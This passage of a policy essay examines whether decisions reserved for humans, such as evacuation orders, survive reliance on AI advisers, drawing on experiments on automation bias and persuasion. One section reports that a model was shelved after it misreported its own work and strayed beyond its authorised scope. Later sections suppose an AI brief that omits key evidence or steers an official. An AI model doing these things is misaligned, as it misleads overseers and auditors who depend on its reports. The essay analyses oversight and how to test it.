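The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

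Suppose an official asks an AI system and a human specialist about a disputed permit, and their answers disagree. If she chats with the AI for 14 minutes, the typical length in the experiments on opinions, and it makes 37 claims, she has about 23 seconds to read and judge each one. The specialist may lose the argument because he types more slowly. The official could reduce the AI's speed advantage by asking each for one page and taking a day to check what they wrote.

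The experiments do not show that the official would give in, because the researchers told the AI to persuade and the participants had no professional duty to get the answer right. Knowing the subject gave only modest protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. The AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but the official might sign the permit the same afternoon, before the effect faded.

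People can also prefer an AI adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But donations did not differ between participants who had an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. The AI and human advisers suggested almost identical amounts, about £36.

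### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are a popular remedy with mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers.

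Giving people sources they can check works better. *Is That Clear?* reports that such sources helped people reject wrong answers, although people also asked fewer follow-up questions. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for American courts that must decide whether to rule against people who never responded to a lawsuit. It checks a case against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. For requirements that involved long searches through documents, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, compared with users who had no AI. The fixed list probably also makes omissions easier to notice, because users can see which requirements have no answer.

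Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. This may help explain why Kahn and colleagues' participants, who had already committed to an answer, were misled less often than Dratsch's radiologists, though the tasks were very different. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the effect of order directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

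Such general caution can do more harm than good. If the software is usually right, people who become equally wary of all its advice will reject more right recommendations than wrong ones, like the operator who vetoes strikes at random. Deciding first improves decisions only if it helps people tell which advice is wrong, or if wrongly following the software is much worse than wrongly overruling it.

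The evidence that training helps comes largely from the cadets, who study AI and military decision-making. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. They still followed wrong advice less often after the statistical model adjusted for this difference.

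*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites evidence that doctors may benefit more from language models if they have been trained in AI. But faulty advice can still mislead trained doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73%.

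Displaying uncertainty changes how much people rely on advice. In an experiment with 404 people by Kim and colleagues (2024), a medical search tool that began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" persuaded fewer people, and participants' own answers were more accurate. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets were responding to a description that had no connection with whether the advice was right. An agency that displays confidence levels has to make sure they match the software's actual error rates.

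Feedback had the largest effect of the remedies with comparable figures. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, it cut the share of students misled by a consistently wrong adviser from 48% to 21%. A manager could imitate this by giving staff old cases with known outcomes and then telling them the answers. But feedback also raised trust in the good adviser, so the cases would need to include some that the software usually gets wrong.

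### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Many laws rely on people to catch software's mistakes. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such laws have two flaws. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the laws assume. Second, an agency may adopt a faulty tool because it expects a human to catch the errors, which gives the public a false sense of security and makes it harder to hold vendors and policymakers accountable. Green therefore wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

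One reply is that many experiments tested the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias gave experts familiar work, and the studies that did find the bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it.

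There are also successes outside the laboratory. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given workers wrong risk scores for some calls. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a hospital trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and those of specialists who did not. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on judges and concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on their pretrial and sentencing decisions.

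The evidence on judges is ambiguous, because a judge who ignores the software avoids its errors but also gains nothing from it. The hotline is a stronger counterexample to Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because its workers could check the score against what the caller told them and the family's records. The claim is therefore too broad, although Dratsch's experienced radiologists could also check the AI's advice against the image and were misled anyway. Green's point about false security is better supported, since laws on oversight seldom require the time, evidence and feedback that help people catch errors.

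Few of the people in these experiments held the kind of decisions that are reserved for humans, and they had little to lose. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, and the people who gave to charity in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had £1 to spend. *Is That Clear?* notes that people rely less on bad advice when checking it is more worthwhile, so a judge or commander might do better than these volunteers. Time pressure tends to make people rely on bad advice more.

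Real software is also wrong much less often than the advice in many experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when a tool is consistently accurate. If one in a hundred of the AI's penalty notices were wrong, the official who signs 120 a day would see about one wrong notice a day. An experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong cannot show whether she would still be looking for errors that rare.

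## Do reserved domains survive AI-mediated information?

An official who searches carefully for errors can only search the material she has. Much of it may be AI-mediated information, which an AI system has selected, summarised, ranked or interpreted before she sees it. Suppose that a state's law lets only the governor order the evacuation of a town. An old dam above one town has a crack, and an AI system reads the engineers' reports and briefs her. A sceptic could argue as follows:

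1. The reservation protects human influence only if the governor's judgment can change the outcome.
2. Her judgment depends on the information she has.
3. An AI system selects that information.
4. She cannot check it independently.
5. Therefore the system settles the outcome, and only the form of the reservation survives.

As with the commander's list of targets, the argument does not require a scheming machine or a broken rule. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific research. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim because each of the four premises is only partly true. But in some offices all four are nearly true, and reserving decisions for humans there protects very little.

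### What a signature still protects

The first premise is right about influence. *Human-controllable AI* holds that human authority is effective only if human choices shape the outcome, so a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool must be able to change its conclusion and have the change take effect. But reserving a decision also has effects that don't depend on how well the governor judges each case. This is part of the case for accepting approval "regardless of how freely given", as the US Supreme Court does with private bodies.

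Voters know whom to remove because she signs the order, so she has a reason to ask questions before signing. That incentive only works if somebody finds out about mistakes. If the town evacuates and the dam holds, nobody can easily tell whether the order was foolish or prudent.

Requiring the governor's signature also gives her a veto. She needs no engineering knowledge to refuse an order that would evacuate half the state because of one cracked dam. She is much less likely to refuse an order that is wrong by a plausible margin, such as one that evacuates 8,000 people when 500 are in danger. The veto therefore limits how bad a decision can be but does little about ordinary errors.

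Finally, requiring a signature makes a breach visible. If software ordered an evacuation by itself, people would see the buses and ask who had signed the order. The requirement also keeps the decision with the governor's office, so a later governor who wanted to use that power properly could hire engineers and read their reports. If the law had given the decision to the software, she would first have to persuade the legislature to give it back.

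### What the governor knows without the system

The second premise leaves out what people bring to a decision. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi calls the use of nuclear weapons an inherently political decision, in which a president draws on experience and feelings as well as analysis. The host, Jordan Schneider, gives the example of a computer that calculates a 97% chance that a strike would kill Iran's leader but cannot reliably predict who would replace him. Similarly, when his screens showed missiles, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov relied on his own idea of how a war would start.

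Values and experience cannot replace facts, however. A governor willing to accept considerable hardship to save lives will evacuate if the dam has a 10% chance of failing this week, but probably not if the chance is 0.01%. Her values are the same in both cases, but her decision depends on an estimate that comes from someone else.

The third premise is becoming more accurate. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements describes organisations using AI to sort incoming cases, propose options, summarise long material and test trade-offs. Park adds that the organisation doesn't fully control how its system does these jobs. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, and the organisation's instructions and users' questions cannot undo the vendor's choices. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the organisation relies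 on a system whose limits another company sets.

Park measures how hard those limits are to shift. If a model recommends the same one of two options 90% of the time, instructions must move it by at least 0.51 nats, a unit of distance between probability distributions, before it favours the other. The distance rises to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. In tests on 20 two-option scenarios, an open model from Meta was much less able to change its recommendation after this training, even when circumstances justified a change. In a separate ranking task, the training also changed which groups of people the model ranked highest. The governor's staff might therefore tell the system to give more weight to farmers who would lose their animals, and find that its advice hardly changes.

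Some of this rigidity is desirable, since a system that anyone could talk out of caution would be dangerous. There were also few scenarios, and Park could only infer the commercial models' limits from their behaviour. The governor can still disagree with the advice, but she may take all of it for an assessment of her dam when part of it reflects priorities that a company set for all its customers.

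### Human staff and AI advisers

Leaders have always made decisions based on what their staff chose to tell them, as Henry Wallace did with the stockyard rates. If that alone made it meaningless to reserve a decision for a particular person, most reservations would have been meaningless long before computers. A sceptic therefore has to show that AI advisers are different from human staff.

One difference is ability, and the economic model of Aghion and Tirole shows why it matters. A boss investigates a decision and learns which option is best for her with probability E. If she learns it, she chooses that option and gains B. If not, she accepts her subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate knows the options with probability e, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Before the cost of investigating, her expected gain is:

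EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.9 and E is 20%. With a human assistant who knows the options 60% of the time, the boss gains about 63. With an AI system that knows them 95% of the time, she gains about 88. She is much better off with the AI, but its proposals settle 76% of decisions, compared with 48% for the assistant's. Each extra percentage point of E is also worth less to her, about 0.15 with the AI compared with 0.46 with the assistant. A sensible boss will therefore investigate less as her adviser improves, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

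This is harmless if α really is 0.9. If it is 0.5 because the system's training fits her aims badly, each extra point is worth about 0.53 and she is investigating far too little. She knows α in the model, but a governor with a new AI system does not, and can learn it only by doing the investigating that no longer seemed worthwhile.

Another difference is that one company may supply many offices, which then share the same errors, as headquarters using the same targeting software would. Buying from different companies only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar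 mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates by any standard, but those whom the models misjudged had few other firms that would interview them.

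Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. That measure exaggerates how much the models share a flaw, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even though they were only equally ignorant. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one defines independence and which models and questions one compares. Some wrong answers are plausible to people as well as to models.

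The objection matters for the comparison with human staff, who may find the same questions hard. It matters less to a governor who wants a second opinion, because if two systems miss the same crack, she won't learn of it from either, whatever the cause.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, which gave them more protection against the models' errors than an official has when she knows less than her adviser.

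AI advisers can also answer every objection in seconds, which was much of their advantage over champion debaters in the persuasion experiments. Nobody can hold them to account the way they can hold a human aide, who may lose a career or go to prison for lying under oath. A government can switch off an AI system or sue its supplier, but neither threat necessarily affects how the system writes its next brief. A human aide can also resign in protest or warn a journalist. Rozenshtein suggests that the slowness, independence and dissent of civil servants may help protect a country from tyranny.

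AI also has advantages as an adviser. Testing for tracking by changing one fact in a file works much better on software than on a human assistant, who would remember the file. Caputo notes that an algorithm is often easier to explain and correct than a person.

### When the holder can check

The fourth premise is the most important. If the governor can find out that a brief is wrong, AI mediation leaves her in about the same position leaders have always been in.

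She doesn't need to be as expert as the system, because she can demand its reasons and its record, as Caputo would. She can also check a sample. Suppose AI briefs on water permits leave out something important in 10% of cases. If an engineer redoes 30 of them from the original documents, and recognises such omissions when she sees them, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling works for decisions that recur, but a governor may order only one evacuation in her career, and no country has had enough nuclear crises to sample. The premise is therefore closest to true for the rare, grave decisions that people most want to reserve for humans.

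Checking the record also fails if the system misreports its own work. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting its work to users. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of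 giving up early, and that Jain found it difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope.

The decision is evidence that a supplier can find such a fault and give up a launch because of it. But OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and outsiders have little way to judge either. The reports also concern a model carrying out tasks rather than briefing an official, though the fault would matter to the official too. If a system's account lists all 40 inspection reports as read when it has read only 30, an auditor who relies on that account will find nothing wrong. The state should therefore take its record of what the model read from a source the model cannot write to, such as the file server's log of opened documents.

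### If the machine judges better

A critic from the other side would call protecting the governor's judgment a mistake, because people may make worse decisions than machines. Caputo cites research in which algorithms made better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. Schneider would always choose a self-driving taxi over an average human driver, and expects that within five or ten years AI will gather intelligence and select targets better than tired young officers.

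Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control over nuclear weapons create an "illusion of safety", because errors can get through even when people are part of the system. They would instead limit the outcome, for example by requiring the risk of accidental launch to stay below one in ten million a year, and let each state decide how to meet that limit. Nuclear power regulators already set limits like this. To estimate the risk, analysts would list what could start an accident and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails.

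Suppose an AI system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Automatic checks miss one such report in 1,000, and officers miss one in 100 of those that remain. The risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million a year, which is ten times the limit. Now suppose the officers see only a summary from the same AI system and miss half of the false reports. The risk rises fiftyfold, although the number of people in the loop has not changed. Even someone who judges safeguards only by results therefore has reason to care how people get their information. Saltini and Pan concede that it may be impossible to quantify such risks with confidence.

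The critic's argument is strong where people agree on the aim and can measure the result, as with reading mammograms. Reserving such a decision for a less accurate person can lead to avoidable deaths. An evacuation is only partly like this. The chance that the dam fails is a question of fact, and the system may well estimate it better than the governor, but how much hardship to accept for greater safety is a value judgment. She could accept the system's probability and decide in advance to evacuate above 2%, which would leave the trade-off to a human. But the software's figure would then trigger the order, so she would have to know how accurate its figures are.

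### Repairs and what they cost

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what reviewers need: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Most proposed fixes supply only one of these and can fail because the others are missing.

The most direct fix is to reserve the steps that inform a decision as well, as the 2022 pledges on "informing" nuclear decisions partly do. Taken literally, this would require a great deal of human work. If there are 400 reports of 50 pages each on the dam, one engineer reading a page every two minutes would need about 17 working weeks. Keeping AI out of these steps would also give up benefits. Chris McGuire, the other official in the ChinaTalk interview, calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve the detection of attacks. He would reserve only the decision to use the weapons.

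A narrower version reserves for humans particular acts within the steps that inform a decision. For example, only a named engineer may rate a dam as safe, and only an officer may declare that an attack is under way. An inspector can check who made the rating or declaration. But the engineer may be reading an AI summary herself, and then the sceptic's argument applies to her too, unless somebody in the chain has looked at the dam.

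A second repair is to give the governor a source of information that doesn't pass through the AI system, just as warning officers have separate radars and satellites. She could telephone the dam keeper or hear from the town's residents, who may know that fallen trees have blocked the spillway since spring. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight concentrates too much on the official who uses the AI and too little on whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. For the American government, Rozenshtein proposes restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, and giving courts their own AI experts. Separate channels cost money, and they can merge without anyone deciding that they should. If the dam keeper writes his report with the same AI system, the governor's two sources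 are no longer independent, though they still look separate.

Rival AI advisers from different suppliers are cheaper. Park summarises an economic argument by Dewatripont and Tirole that advocates reveal information selectively, but that competition between them limits the damage because the losing side can appeal. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens this safeguard. If two models both got 100 four-option questions wrong, chance would make them disagree on 67, and each disagreement would warn the reader. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, they would disagree on only 40. That is still useful, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Giving the rivals different documents and telling one to argue against the order would help, though the governor would then have twice as much to read and would have to judge between two persuasive cases.

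Under a default of refusal, nothing happens unless the governor approves it. Under the American telecoms rule, by contrast, a regulator's silence counts as approval. Refusal is a good default for arrests, air strikes and nuclear launches, where doing nothing is usually the smaller mistake, but not for the dam, where people drown if the governor wrongly refuses. It also doesn't help when a hurried official approves everything. An adviser can also change what a refusal does, for example by asking whether to lift an evacuation alert instead of whether to issue one.

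The last repair is a minimum time for each decision. If a state decides 12,000 permits a year and requires two hours of human reading for each, it needs about 15 full-time officials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that people who refuse to rely on AI will fall behind competitors who do, until they have little choice but to rely on it too. That is a serious problem for companies and for armies at war, but much less so for a court or a governor, who has no rival that could take the case or order the evacuation first. However, the extra time is of little use if a governor has only the AI brief to read.

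### Two ways to write the rule for an AI system

These repairs bind people and institutions. Developers can also give the AI system itself a rule, through its training or instructions. The rule could forbid the system from ever taking the reserved action, or require it to leave the person with the reserved power able to decide otherwise.

The first is far easier to enforce. The state can deny the system the codes that send an evacuation order, and search the logs for attempts. Jain's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra's scope was partly of this type, since the model could continue a task without asking permission. The reserved action still needs a definition, though. Vaddi imagines a future president approving one broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region choose their own strikes. A lawyer could argue either that the president made the reserved decision or that the weapons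 made hundreds of such decisions.

In the second wording, "able" has to mean that the governor has what she would need to reach a different conclusion for good reasons. If "able" meant only the legal power to refuse, the rule would add nothing to the first wording, because she always has that power.

If the dam really is about to fail, and the system answers all the governor's objections and convinces her to order the evacuation, it has obeyed the first rule. The second rule should not be read as forbidding the system to leave her with no real doubt, because it would then have to argue badly when it is right. A better test, based on the philosophers' idea of tracking, is whether she would have decided differently if the facts had been different. Officials in training could receive the same file from a system that sometimes argues for the wrong side. If 85% of them evacuate when it argues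 for evacuation and 85% stay put when it argues against, the system is deciding. If they mostly reject the bad argument, their judgment still matters. An official who would have followed a false case just as readily made the right decision only because the system was accurate.

In the second case, the brief leaves out a diver's report that the crack is decades old and stable, and the governor evacuates 8,000 people unnecessarily. The first rule is again intact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered partly to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. By that standard, the governor has lost power although nobody overruled her, so the second rule identifies a real problem.

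Every summary leaves things out, so the rule gives the system no clear guidance unless it lists specific duties. It could require the system to state which documents it read and which it left out, give the strongest evidence against its own recommendation, and link each claim to its source. The system still cannot report omissions it has not noticed, so people have to look for them, for instance by planting a report that should change the advice and checking whether it reaches the governor.

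The second wording should also limit only the system's own conduct. If it made preserving the governor's ability to decide otherwise a goal, the system might hide sound advice to avoid influencing her, or obstruct another adviser who seemed too persuasive. A workable rule would forbid the system to take the reserved action, or to steer the governor by withholding or distorting information she would need in order to refuse. The state could enforce the first prohibition with access controls, but would have to test regularly for violations of the second.

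Neither wording handles the third case, in which one system advises every branch of government. The legislature uses it to draft a law on emergency evacuations. The governor uses it to decide that the dam is an emergency. When residents sue, the judge asks it whether the evidence was adequate. The system has misread the dam's construction date, so it gives all three the same wrong answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if AI helps to draft laws, interpret them and even decide cases, the law could become too complex for people to deal with directly. Rozenshtein notes that Congress already depends on the executive for much of the information it needs to oversee national security, and that a president's own AI might soon assess which threats count as emergencies.

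The system has taken no reserved action, and it may have left each person it advised able to disagree. The problem is that the three offices share an adviser. A court exists partly to catch a governor's mistakes, and it cannot catch a mistake it has also made. If each office independently misses 10% of errors, all three will miss one error in 1,000. If they share one adviser and always miss the same errors, all three will miss one in ten.

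An AI system cannot prevent this by behaving well in any one conversation, and it may lack information about who its other users are, so the duty has to fall on the people who buy it. They could require different suppliers for different branches, forbid the systems to share files or memory, and have the judge's system work from the original evidence rather than the governor's brief. Since models from different companies still make similar mistakes, the court would also need its own engineer who has seen the dam.
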